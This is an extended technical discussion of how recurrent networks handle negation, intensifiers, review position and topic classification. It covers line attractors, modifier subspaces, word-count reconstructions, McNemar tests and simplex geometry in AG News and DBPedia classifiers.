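Computational linguists had studied negation and intensifiers long before anyone looked for their effects in recurrent networks. In *Contextual Valence Shifters*, Polanyi and Zaenen (2006) argued that counting positive and negative words often gives the wrong result, because context can change a word's valence. They proposed simple arithmetic for the most common cases. "Clever" has a value of +2, and "not" reverses it to −2. Intensifiers strengthen or weaken a word's value by one point, so "suspicious" goes from −2 to −3 in "deeply suspicious", and "efficient" goes from +2 to +1 in "rather efficient".

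Taboada and colleagues objected that reversal fails for strong words. On SO-CAL's scale from −5 to +5, "excellent" has a value of +5. Reversal makes "not excellent" as bad as "atrocious", at −5, though most people would take it as a much milder criticism. They therefore had negation shift a value by 4 points towards the opposite side. They also treated intensifiers as percentages, so that "very" adds 25% to whatever value follows. The two rules for negation give different results:

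| Phrase | Value without "not" | With reversal | With a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| not good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| not very good | +3.75 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| not terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |

Reversal makes "not very good" more negative than "not good", whereas the shift makes it less negative, which is closer to how people use the phrase.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, compared the rules with human ratings. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains a rating between 0 and 1 for every phrase in its sentences, including the phrase after a negator and the whole negated phrase. Zhu and colleagues collected 2,261 such pairs and used 416 of them for testing. They measured the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating:

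| Rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reversal | 0.148 |
| Shift by one constant | 0.145 |
| Shift by a constant for each negator and each polarity | 0.139 |
| Neural network that reads the whole phrase | 0.110 |

The shift is only about 2% better than reversal. A recursive neural network gives the largest improvement. It builds a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts, so it can account for what is being negated. Negators also differ from one another. "Is never" shifts the rating by 0.26 on average, significantly more than "do not". Four of the five most frequent negators shift positive and negative phrases by significantly different amounts.

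Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite this study when they say that the GRU agrees with linguistics, and in particular that addition describes negation better than multiplication. The study is weak evidence for that contrast, given how little separates reversal from a constant shift. The GRU's barcodes could be used to test whether its negation is also closer to addition. Under exact reversal, the barcode value of a word would be −2 times its ordinary effect, so "awesome" would have a much more negative value than "good". Under a constant shift, all positive words would have the same negative value, and all negative words the same positive one. Plotting the barcode of "not" against the ordinary effects of the 200 words would show which pattern is closer, but they do not report such a comparison.

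A later experiment with people is also evidence against exact reversal. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, had 78 participants read phrases such as "really not good" and move a mouse cursor to a position on a scale, for instance from "bad" to "good". Participants placed negated adjectives nearer the middle of the scale than plain ones. Their ratings of "not good" moved towards "bad" but never as far as their ratings of "bad" itself. The result was the same in a replication with 55 new participants, who received no feedback on their ratings.

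After a negated adjective appeared, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective's own side of the scale and turned towards the opposite side only after about 700 milliseconds. Zuanazzi and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which readers first take in "good" and then correct for "not". In the GRU, "not" changes the input Jacobian before "good" arrives, so the correction is already in place. The network may therefore resemble human readers in the result of negation but not in the steps that lead to it. The comparison is loose, since several of the scales, such as "cold" to "hot", have nothing to do with sentiment.

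### Untested constructions

The published tests of the Yelp GRU focus on single negators and intensifiers placed before the word they modify. Polanyi and Zaenen describe many other constructions that affect sentiment. "Barely" turns "sufficient" into a criticism, "fail" does the same to "succeed", and "although" cancels the praise in "Although Boris is brilliant at math, he is a horrible teacher". Modal verbs and conditionals describe things that did not happen, and reported speech expresses someone else's opinion.

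The search for modifiers could have detected single words such as "barely" and "should", but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo show no barcodes for them. Zhu and colleagues found that "barely" changes ratings about as much as some negators do, so it should lie on the same side of the modifier subspace as "not". SO-CAL ignores the valence of any word that shares a clause with a modal verb, so it gives "great" a value of zero in "This should have been a great movie". To do the same, a GRU would need a barcode for "should" equal to −1 times each word's ordinary effect, which is half of what full reversal requires. The effect would also have to last through the three words between "should" and "great".

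Combined modifiers such as "not very good" are another gap. "Not" and "very" push the state in opposite directions. If the two pushes added up, they would partly cancel, and the GRU's prediction would be less negative for "not very good" than for "not good", as under the shift rule. But "very" arrives after "not" has changed the input Jacobian, so it may push the state differently than usual. The toy language included such combinations, but with exact reversal as the rule and a target at every word.

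The GRU reads from left to right, so when a modifier follows its word, the word has already moved the state along the line. Changing the input Jacobian then can't undo the movement. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expect such modifiers to appear in a bidirectional network, which also reads the text from end to beginning. Their example is the suffix "-less" in "soulless".

Irony can require the same kind of correction. In "The very brilliant organizer failed to solve the problem", an example from Polanyi and Zaenen, "very" strengthens "brilliant", and the GRU would add a large positive amount to its total. Then "failed" turns the compliment into an insult. To subtract what "brilliant" added, the network would need a record of that amount, but the position along the line stores only the sum.

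## Extra weight at the start and end of reviews, and a word-count model of the GRU

In the Yelp GRU, a word's effect on the final score depends on its position in the review as well as on the modifiers before it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the first few words and the last 20 or so affect the score more than the words in between. The extra weight at the start comes from the GRU's initial state, and the weight at the end comes from the way each word's effect settles after the GRU reads it.

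### The first words

The GRU's initial hidden state, h₀, is a vector of parameters trained along with the weights. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find it far from the line attractor, since the obvious starting point for a network that counts is the middle of the line, where the total is zero.

They then computed the barcode of h₀, which gives the change in each word's immediate effect relative to a state on the line. It resembles the barcode of "extremely", in that positive words raise the score more than usual and negative words lower it more. The starting state also has a large displacement along both components of the modifier subspace. The GRU therefore starts every review as if it had just processed an intensifier. If this displacement decays as fast as that of an average modifier word, little of it is left after ten words. The extra weight goes to openings such as "Great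 place" or "Terrible service".

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether accuracy depends on this emphasis on the start of reviews by removing the part of h₀ that lies in the modifier subspace, without changing the rest of the GRU. Test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.23 points, or 1,150 reviews. Removing two random directions from h₀ made no difference. The larger experiment in the previous section removed the modifier subspace after every word, so it also removed this emphasis, at least from the second word on. A small part of its four-point drop may therefore come from losing the emphasis rather than from losing the effects of negation or intensifiers.

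### The last words

As in the two-unit network of the first section, part of a word's effect is temporary. A positive or negative word changes the GRU's score strongly at first, and over about 50 tokens the change shrinks to a lasting value. The last words of a long review count at nearly their full initial strength because the GRU gives its answer before their effects have had time to shrink, as the effects of words in the middle have.

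Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced this to two modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with time constants of 19.57 and 6.63 tokens. They linearised the GRU around a typical fixed point, removed modes one at a time, and measured how much the immediate effect of positive and negative words changed. Let v be a word's lasting effect on the score, and let a and b be the parts it adds through the two modes. With k words still to come, its effect on the final score is about

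v + a e^(−k/19.57) + b e^(−k/6.63)

After 20 words, 36% of a and 5% of b remain. After 50 words, 8% of a and almost none of b remain. Removing both modes from the full network's hidden state reduced or eliminated the temporary part of the response to "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful".

The paper numbers these modes 78 and 194. If the numbering runs from slowest to fastest, as in the 2019 study, 77 other modes decay more slowly than mode 78. A long time constant alone would then not be enough to make a mode matter for the score.

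To measure the effect on accuracy, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review, so the temporary effects had time to fade before the readout. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.2 points, or 1,000 reviews. Padding is less precise than editing h₀ because it also lets the running total drift for 50 more steps. If the slowest mode had a time constant of 1,000 words, the total would shrink by about 5%, which could change the predicted label of a review close to the threshold.

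### How much 68 or 20 reviews can show

The GRU misclassifies about 1,660 of some 40,000 test reviews, so the two interventions increase its errors by about 4% and 1%. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report how many reviews changed label in each direction, which is needed to judge whether these increases could be due to chance.

The standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples is McNemar's test, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain. It ignores the reviews that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the original GRU alone is right on n₁ reviews and the altered GRU alone is right on n₂, the test computes

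χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example with two models that score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 cases. If the better model alone is right on 11 cases and the other alone is right on 1, χ² is 8.3. If the counts are 25 and 15, the accuracy gap is the same, but χ² is only 2.5.

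For the start of reviews, n₁ − n₂ is 68, so the drop is significant if fewer than about 1,200 reviews, or 3% of the test set, changed label. That seems likely, since the change to h₀ mainly affects the first ten words. For the end of reviews, the difference is 20, which is significant only if no more than 104 reviews changed label, for example 62 from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. Padding every review with 50 tokens could easily change more labels than that.

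The drops on the training set are too large to be due to chance. They would be insignificant only if the interventions changed the labels of more than half of the 500,000 training reviews. But the end effect is four times as large on the training set as on the test set, which suggests that much of the extra weight on the last words fits peculiarities of the training reviews. The start effect carries over better to the test set.

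Both interventions measure how much accuracy a trained network loses without the extra emphasis. This loss may differ from the benefit of the emphasis because, as in the test that removed the modifier subspace, the GRU's word weights may no longer be the best ones after the change. A fairer comparison would train a second GRU with h₀ fixed on the line and see whether it ends up less accurate.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo presume that the GRU learned its starting state because it improves performance in training. A bias towards certain positions can also be a side effect of how recurrent networks learn. In *Why and when should you pool?* (2020), Maini, Kolluru and colleagues studied bidirectional LSTMs, which classify a text from the final state of each direction. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at each position, which determines how much the network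 can learn from that position. After the LSTM had trained on 500 IMDB reviews, the gradient in the middle of the text had fallen to the order of 10⁻⁶. With a training set of only 1,000 reviews, the LSTM reached almost 100% training accuracy while still relying on the words at the two ends.

This could explain part of the extra weight on the last words in the Yelp GRU, but not the extra weight on the first. The GRU reads in one direction, so the first words are farthest from its readout and would get the weakest gradients. The explanation is also less convincing for a network trained on 500,000 reviews, because Maini and colleagues found that the gradients for words in the middle recover as training goes on.

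### A formula for the input Jacobian

An intensifier, a negator and the starting state all act by displacing the hidden state from the line, and the displacement changes the input Jacobian. A short formula can describe this change. Let d = h − h⋆ be the displacement from a point h⋆ on the line. For small d, the input Jacobian changes in proportion to it:

J_inp(h⋆ + d) ≈ J_inp(h⋆) + Σᵢ dᵢ ∂J_inp/∂hᵢ

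This sum has one matrix for every hidden unit. But modifiers push the state almost entirely into a few directions m₁, m₂ and so on, which we can take to be perpendicular and of length 1. The displacement is then approximately Σₚ (d · mₚ) mₚ. Substituting this and collecting the derivatives along each direction mₚ into a single matrix Aₚ gives

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h⋆) + Σₚ ((h_mod − h⋆) · mₚ) Aₚ

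The dot product measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in direction mₚ, and Aₚ describes how a push of length 1 in that direction changes the effect of every word in the vocabulary. The formula is bilinear, so the response is proportional to the next word's vector for a fixed displacement, and the extra response is proportional to the displacement for a fixed word.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured the GRU's input Jacobian after each modifier word and fitted the directions and matrices Aₚ to those measurements, rather than computing the matrices as derivatives. The formula can therefore also work for displacements too large for a first-order expansion. One term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words, two terms 96%, and three terms 98%. These percentages are for the modifier words used in the fit, with the Jacobian measured immediately after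 each one. It would take a separate check to tell whether the same formula predicts the Jacobian at h₀ or after a combination such as "not very".

### From the formula to a word-count model

Multiplying the input Jacobian by the readout vector w gives one number for each word in the vocabulary. On the line, wᵀJ_inp(h⋆) gives each word's ordinary effect on the score, which corresponds to its weight β in a bag-of-words model. Each wᵀAₚ gives a further list of weights, β_mod, whose effect fades to zero as the state returns to the line.

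Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built this behaviour into a bag-of-words model. Each modifier word has a strength α and a time constant τ, and k words later it contributes α e^(−k/τ) to a modifier signal s. With one list of extra weights, the model is

score = b + Σₜ (βₜ + sₜ β_mod,ₜ)

where βₜ and β_mod,ₜ are the two weights of the word at position t, and sₜ is the sum of the contributions of all modifiers up to that point.

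The phrase "not good but very friendly" shows how it works, with invented numbers. "Not" has strength −4 and "very" has strength +2, both halve at each word (a time constant of about 1.4 words), and b is zero.

| Word | β | β_mod | Signal s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| good | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| but | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| very | 0 | 0 | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 | 0 |
| friendly | +2 | +1 | −0.25 + 1 = 0.75 | +2.75 |

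The phrase scores +1.75, compared with +3 in an ordinary bag-of-words model. "Not" reverses "good", and "very" strengthens "friendly". The lingering effect of "not" also takes 0.25 off "friendly", even though "but" has ended the negation, because the model has no rule for clause boundaries.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained several versions of the model, some of which include 400 modifier words. In the simplest version with modifiers, a modifier rescales a word's ordinary weight β, so the word contributes (1 + s)β. Negation can then weaken or reverse a word's contribution only in proportion to its original weight. Separate β_mod weights allow other patterns, including the constant shift that Taboada and colleagues preferred to reversal.

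The models account for position effects by treating the start and end of a review as two additional modifiers. The start signal fades from the first word onwards, and the end signal fades backwards from the last word. Each modifier can either rescale the ordinary weights or have its own list of extra weights.

The models with β_mod weights have three such lists, one for each term of the bilinear formula. In the paper's printed formula, though, each modifier has only one strength and one time constant, which apply to all three lists. The lists therefore always share a multiplier and add up to a single list. The stated parameter count, with two per modifier word, fits this reading. If the models were trained with the printed formula, "not" and "extremely" can differ in sign, size and duration but not in which words they affect most. The rebuilt model is then closer to the one-term bilinear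 formula, which captures 83% of the variation, than to the three-term version.

### The 2020 accuracies

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report these test accuracies:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| + start and end, rescaled weights | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| + start and end, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| + modifier words, rescaled weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
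| + modifier words, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| + modifier words, start and end, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 89.55% |

The full model recovers 90.7% of the GRU's advantage over the bag-of-words model on Yelp, which matches the paper's claim of more than 90%. The bag-of-words model scores 93.57, the full model 95.63 and the GRU 95.84, so the full model gains 2.06 points of the GRU's 2.27-point lead. The abstract of the talk at ICML (2020), the machine learning conference that published the paper, gives the figure as more than 85%.

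The GRU's remaining lead of 0.21 points amounts to about 84 test reviews. The GRU and the full model could disagree on anywhere from 84 to 3,400 reviews, depending on how much their errors overlap. By McNemar's test, the GRU's lead is significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 1,800. So we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the full model has recovered 90% of the advantage or all of it.

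Modifier words account for most of the gain. With separate weights, they add 1.83 points on Yelp, while the start and end of reviews add at most 0.80. Using separate weights for modifiers instead of rescaling the ordinary weights adds 0.64 points, so a modifier's effect on Yelp is not proportional to the strength of the next word. This is some evidence against exact reversal, but the separate weights can also capture special cases, such as "stars" after a number.

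Rescaling the first and last words in the word-count model adds only four parameters and corrects about 170 Yelp reviews, a gain that would be significant under McNemar's test however much the errors overlap. The model adds up words, so it has no gradients that vanish over a long text. The first and last words of Yelp reviews therefore seem to carry more evidence than the rest, and the GRU's emphasis on them is probably not just a side effect of training. Adding the start and end effects to a word-count model that already has modifiers gains another 0.23 points, and removing both effects from the GRU lost 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22 points. The close match may be a coincidence, since the word-count model relearned all its weights and the GRU did not.

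The comparison differs on IMDB, where the GRU beats the bag-of-words model by only 0.16 points and the full model beats it by 1.28. The full model can hardly be "recovering" the GRU's advantage when it outperforms the GRU by 1.12 points. It trails the LSTM by 0.84 points, recovering 60% of the LSTM's advantage over the bag-of-words model.

The IMDB accuracies are all higher than in the 2019 study. The LSTM's gain of 4.66 points is larger than any difference between models in the 2020 table, so tuning can matter as much as the mechanism. The search for modifiers covered only the Yelp networks. It is unknown what the IMDB LSTM does beyond counting and modifying words.

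### What a rebuilt model can prove

The full model shows that a running total, fading modifiers and extra weight at the start and end of reviews are enough to nearly match the GRU's accuracy on Yelp. Reaching 95.6% on this task therefore doesn't require grammar or long-range reasoning. This is a result about Yelp reviews, and a conclusion about the GRU would also require showing that it gets its accuracy in the same way.

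Other simple models reach the same accuracy by different means. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, trained a linear classifier on Yelp reviews using counts of the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words. It scored 95.64%, compared with 92.24% for their bag-of-words model. The fastText classifier in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) averages learned word vectors and applies a linear layer. It scored 93.8% with single words and 95.7% with word pairs added. Both studies used 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, a slightly different division of the data, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

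Both of these models treat "not good" as an item with its own weight, unrelated to "not bad" except through training, and neither has a modifier that fades. Comparing accuracy can't distinguish this approach from the full model's, but testing unfamiliar phrases could. Suppose the training reviews contain "scrumptious" but never "not scrumptious". A model that counts word pairs has no weight for the new pair, whereas the full model applies the usual signal from "not" to the β_mod weight of "scrumptious". The GRU should also change its response to the new phrase if it works as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe.

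Even the full model processes a review differently from the GRU. Its end-of-review signal runs backwards, so it needs the position of the last word before it can weight the words. The GRU works without that information by giving every word extra weight when it arrives and letting the extra part decay. The two methods can produce the same final score, but their running scores in the middle of a review would differ.

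The best evidence that the GRU uses these ingredients comes from interventions on the GRU itself. Removing the modifier subspace disabled negation and emphasis, and removing two decaying modes reduced the extra effect of recent words. Modifiers also matter more than position in both the interventions and the rebuilt models, and this agreement makes the account more credible than either kind of evidence would alone.

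It is still not a direct test, because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained the full model on the review labels and not on the GRU's behaviour. The model's weights and time constants may therefore differ from the GRU's. Such differences can matter a lot. For the Yelp LSTM, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a linear model trained from scratch did well, while one derived from the LSTM's own Jacobians did much worse. A direct test for the GRU would set the word-count model's parameters from quantities measured in the network, such as the input Jacobian on the line, the matrices Aₚ and the decay times, without retraining. One could then compare the model's score with the GRU's after every word and check whether the two misclassify the same reviews.

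## Networks that sort news and encyclopedia texts into topics

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, Aitken and colleagues found that when a network sorts text into N classes that exclude one another and have no order, its approximate fixed points fill a simplex of N − 1 dimensions. The simplex is a triangle for three classes, such as World, Sports and Business, and a tetrahedron for four. The network therefore stores one number fewer than it would if it kept a running total for each topic. The line attractor of two-label sentiment networks is the case N = 2, where the single number is the balance of positive and negative evidence.

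### Why one dimension drops out

A classifier with exclusive labels converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

p_c = e^(y_c) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + … + e^(y_N))

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Suppose the three scores are counts of the words that point to each topic. A text with counts (5, 2, 2) gets probabilities of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. A text with counts (7, 4, 4) gets the same probabilities, although it contains six more topic words.

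Subtracting the average of the three counts from each count removes the amount common to all three, which does not affect the classification. The counts for both texts then become (2, −1, −1). The subtraction projects out the direction (1, 1, 1). The components of each resulting vector sum to zero, so the vectors lie in a plane. With N classes, the same step leaves N − 1 dimensions.

The plane becomes a triangle because texts have a limited length. In a text of nine words, no count can be negative and the three together cannot exceed nine:

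| Counts | After subtracting the average | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | centre |
| (3, 3, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | centre |
| (5, 2, 2) | (2, −1, −1) | a third of the way to the first corner |
| (9, 0, 0) | (6, −3, −3) | first corner |
| (4, 4, 1) | (1, 1, −2) | towards the edge between the first two corners |

Texts containing only words for one topic reach the corners, and all other texts fall inside. If each count could run from 0 to 9 independently of the others, the counts would fill a cube, which looks like a hexagon when viewed along its diagonal. The three extra corners correspond to counts such as (9, 9, 0), which would take 18 words. By the same reasoning, four counts form a tetrahedron.

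It also gives the directions of the readout vectors. Centring the vector that has a 1 for class c and zeros elsewhere gives a vector with 1 − 1/N in position c and −1/N in the others. Two such vectors have a dot product of −1/N, and each has a squared length of 1 − 1/N. The angle between them is therefore

arccos(−1/(N − 1))

With two classes, the angle between the readout vectors is 180°, so they point in opposite directions along a line. The angle between any two readout vectors is 120° for three classes, about 109.5° for four and about 96.4° for ten. It approaches 90° as the number of classes grows, because evidence for one of many topics is only weak evidence against any other particular topic.

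The derivation shows that the total amount of evidence does not help classify a text, but a network could still store it. The training gradient gives one reason why it would not affect the scores. For a single text, the gradient of the loss with respect to the readout vector of class c is (p_c − t_c) h_T, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both p_c and t_c sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the readout vectors, and an ℓ2 penalty shrinks that sum towards zero. If the readout vectors sum to zero, no change in the hidden state can raise all the scores together.

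### An artificial language with one word per topic

To check the geometry on text whose evidence they knew exactly, Aitken and colleagues built a language with one evidence word for each of N classes and one neutral word. They generated random phrases and labelled each with the class whose evidence word occurred most often.

A network trained on the topic language receives one label per phrase, so it can arrange its memory in any way that produces the right label at the end. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's toy language, by contrast, the GRU had to output the running total after every word, which nearly forced it to store that total on a line. The topic labels still depend on comparing counts, so the result shows what shape the counts take when a network has to keep them, but not that networks count when they process natural text.

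With three classes, the slow points form a roughly equilateral triangle, and the readout vectors point to its corners. An evidence word moves the state towards the corner of its class, and the neutral word leaves it nearly where it was. Aitken and colleagues found the same pattern with up to 10 classes and 10 random initialisations, so a network with 10 classes uses nine dimensions. The repeated initialisations address a weakness of the 2019 sentiment study, which analysed a single network for each combination of architecture and dataset.

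The regular shape is partly due to the design of the language. Swapping two evidence words along with their labels leaves the task unchanged, so no pair of classes should be closer together than any other. The task also requires nine dimensions, because any difference between two counts can decide the label. Real topics lack this symmetry, since business and technology news, for example, share many words. They also don't require all nine dimensions, since a newspaper reader can usually tell the topic without comparing exact totals.

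### AG News and DBPedia

Aitken and colleagues trained networks on three-class and four-class versions of two datasets, AG News and DBPedia. AG News contains short news texts in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. A typical text has about 35 words, a quarter of the length of the Yelp reviews used in the same study. DBPedia contains short descriptions from Wikipedia articles in 14 classes.

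The AG News networks have the predicted geometry. With three classes, the slow points lie in a triangle and the recurrent Jacobian has two slow modes, while with four classes they lie in a tetrahedron and the Jacobian has three. The other modes decay quickly, so any disturbance that moves the state out of the triangle or tetrahedron soon disappears. Aitken and colleagues report the same for DBPedia, though they plot only the four-class networks.

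In the slides for their conference talk, Aitken and colleagues follow a text about an Olympic champion who leaves hospital before a hearing. The network's state moves word by word from its initial point towards the Sports corner. Single words behave much like the evidence words of the artificial language. "Football", for example, pushes the state towards Sports.

The formula for the contribution of one word in the Yelp LSTM extends to several slow modes. If the slow modes have eigenvalues close to 1, a word x changes the final score of class c by about

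Σₐ (w_c · rₐ)(ℓₐ · J_inp x)

where w_c is the readout vector of the class and the sum runs over the N − 1 slow modes. Each word thus has one weight per class. If the readout vectors sum to zero, so do these weights. A sports word might add (−1, +2, −1) to the scores for World, Sports and Business. A word like "government", which occurs in both political and economic news, might add (+1, −2, +1). It would push the state away from Sports, towards the middle of the opposite edge, and leave the choice between the other two open. The network's answer is then approximately that of a bag-of-words model with several classes.

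The triangle and the tetrahedron do not show how closely the networks follow this formula. In the Yelp networks, modifier words changed the response to later words through small displacements that a plot of the main components did not show. Topic classification depends less on such modifiers, since "not a football match" is still about sport. But word order can matter in other ways. "Apple" is evidence for technology in "Apple unveils" and for another topic in "apple harvest". Plots of the slow points cannot show whether the networks distinguish these two uses.

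### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Aitken and colleagues also asked whether they could predict the number of dimensions without training a network. They used latent semantic analysis, a technique from information retrieval that looks for low-dimensional structure in word counts. The first step is to build a matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each class. Each entry is how many times the word occurs in the training texts of that class.

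A singular value decomposition then expresses the matrix as a sum of terms s u vᵀ. In each term, the vector u assigns a number to each word, v assigns a number to each class, and the singular value s is the term's size. A large singular value means that many word counts vary together across the classes. If the columns lie close to a plane, two terms account for nearly all the differences between them.

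An invented example has three topic words and one word that is equally common everywhere:

| Word | World | Sports | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| minister | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| football | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| shares | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| the | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The singular values of this matrix are about 1,563, 30 and 30. The first term mostly reflects how common "the" is, which does not help to tell the classes apart. Subtracting each row's average removes this term. "Minister" becomes (20, −10, −10), "the" becomes (0, 0, 0), and the singular values become 30, 30 and 0. The two remaining contrasts between the classes correspond to the two dimensions of the triangle. The subtraction removes the direction (1, 1, 1), along which changes make no difference to the softmax.

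After this step the columns sum to zero, so N classes give at most N − 1 non-zero singular values. If the topics have clearly different vocabularies, all N − 1 are substantial, and the analysis predicts a full simplex. AG News and DBPedia are therefore an easy test, because the predicted dimension is the highest one possible. The prediction is more informative for classes that share much of their evidence, such as star ratings, for which the networks use a plane.

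Latent semantic analysis treats a text as a bag of words and gives frequent words more influence than rare ones. A classifier may weight words quite differently. For example, a rare team name that occurs only in sports texts barely affects the singular values but may determine the label. Latent semantic analysis is therefore more likely to estimate the number of important contrasts correctly than the weight of any single word.

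*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) later derived a similar link for models trained to predict the next word. It assumes that training can place the vector for each context anywhere, without the constraints of a real architecture. Under this assumption, the directions of the word and context vectors converge to the singular value decomposition factors of a matrix that depends only on which words follow which contexts in the data. For recurrent classifiers, the link between word counts and geometry has been observed, but there is no comparable proof.

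### Attractors or slow points

Aitken and colleagues report that, without input, the state of a trained network drifts faster at some slow points than at others. It is therefore unclear whether the triangle is an attractor in the strict sense or only a region where the drift is slow enough for short texts.

A mode with a time constant of 100 words still holds about 70% of the first word's contribution at the end of a 35-word text. The two secondary modes of the Yelp LSTM have roughly this time constant, and they lost most of the first word's contribution over a full review. The number of modes that can integrate a whole text therefore depends on the text's length, and a network could sort news with modes that decay too quickly to integrate a review.

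An exact continuous attractor would be surprising in any trained network, because almost any small change to the weights destroys it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* gives an example with two units and an exact line of fixed points. After a slight change in the weights, the only fixed points left on the line are either one stable point or two stable points with a saddle between them. The state still returns to the line quickly and then drifts slowly along it. The paper shows more generally that if the state returns to a surface of fixed points fast enough, a small perturbation leaves a nearby surface that still attracts, with slow drift along it.

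The drift limits how long the memory lasts. The error after a time t, averaged over all starting positions, is at most t times the highest speed on the surface. If the state in an AG News network never drifts by more than 0.2% of the triangle's side per word, the average error is at most 7% of the side after 35 words. After 350 words the bound is 70%, which is too loose to guarantee much.

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* tested these ideas on vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs trained to track an angle, with 10 networks for each combination of architecture, activation function and size. All the solutions had a slow ring, and most rings contained a few isolated fixed points. Networks that did equally well over the 256 steps of a training trial could differ widely when run for longer. Each state eventually settled at one of the stable points, so a ring with more of them preserved the angle better.

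The position of the stable points would determine how a topic classifier handles a very long text. If they were at the corners, a slight lead for Sports would grow during a stretch of neutral words until the network assigned the text to Sports with near certainty. If the only stable point were at the centre, the network would lose the evidence from earlier words. Running the AG News networks for several hundred steps without input would distinguish these cases. The difference hardly matters within 35 words, and "attractor" is a reasonable name if it means that the network's state returns quickly to the triangle, not that it stays perfectly still there.

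The outline of the region is less certain than its dimension, because the search for fixed points starts near states that the network visits. By the argument from text length, running totals fill a triangle even if the slow points extend beyond it in all directions, and the search would still find mostly points inside. The corners may therefore mark the limit of the evidence in a typical text rather than an edge in the dynamics. Testing the network on a text that repeats "football" 200 times would help distinguish the two. If the state stops at the corner, the network has its own boundary, but if it continues past the corner, the triangle is only the part of a larger slow plane that ordinary texts reach.

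### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described simplexes in image classifiers without recurrence in August 2020, two months before Aitken and colleagues posted their paper. For *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they trained 480 models, using three architectures and seven standard datasets, and continued training after the models labeled practically every training image correctly.

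An image classifier of this kind turns each image into a feature vector in its last layer and then applies readout vectors, just as a text classifier does with its final hidden state. As training continued, four changes happened together, which Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse. The feature vectors of each class gathered around their average. These class averages, measured from the overall average, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C classes. The readout vectors lined up with the class averages. The classifier also came to assign each image to the class with the nearest average.

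The softmax argument for the text networks gives the same cosine, with C in place of N. This arrangement separates every pair of classes by the same angle, and makes that angle as large as possible. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list the usual conditions for it: training towards zero loss, labels without errors, classes of equal size, and no more classes than hidden dimensions. AG News has four classes of equal size, and a network with 256 units has far more dimensions than four classes require.

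Neural collapse can thus account for the corners. If training favors readout vectors that point as far away from one another as possible, three of them will form angles of 120° whether the network processes text or images. In that case, the directions of the readout vectors in the AG News networks are not evidence of counting, because a network that keeps no running total would have them too.

Neural collapse cannot explain the slow points between the corners. An image classifier computes its feature vector in a single pass, so there is no later step in which the vector could persist or drift. A recurrent network has to preserve its state partway through a text until the next informative word. A network with one stable point at each corner and nothing in between could satisfy all four properties of neural collapse, but it would settle on a topic after a few words, like a sentiment network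 with only two stable states. The interior slow points let the network maintain a small lead for Sports without amplifying it.

The two ideas conflict over where texts of the same class end. If the network keeps a plain running total, a text with 15 sports words ends farther from the centre than one with five, so the final states of a class spread along a line from the centre to the corner. Under complete neural collapse, both texts would end at the same point. The spread of the final states within each class would show how far an AG News network had moved from counting towards collapse. One would have to measure this spread on the training texts, because Papyan and colleagues observed the collapse there.

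### Squares in place of tetrahedra

Aitken and colleagues found that a strong ℓ2 penalty flattened the tetrahedron into a square in networks trained on the four classes of AG News. These networks integrated along two dimensions instead of three, and each class was adjacent to two others and opposite the third.

A square can still separate four classes, but it loses information because strong evidence for two opposite classes cancels out. If Sports is opposite Business and World is opposite Technology, the square's two coordinates are the Sports count minus the Business count and the World count minus the Technology count. For a text with 6 Sports words, 5 Business words, 3 World words and 1 Technology word, the coordinates are 1 and 2, so the text lies closest to the World corner even though it has twice as many Sports words as World words.

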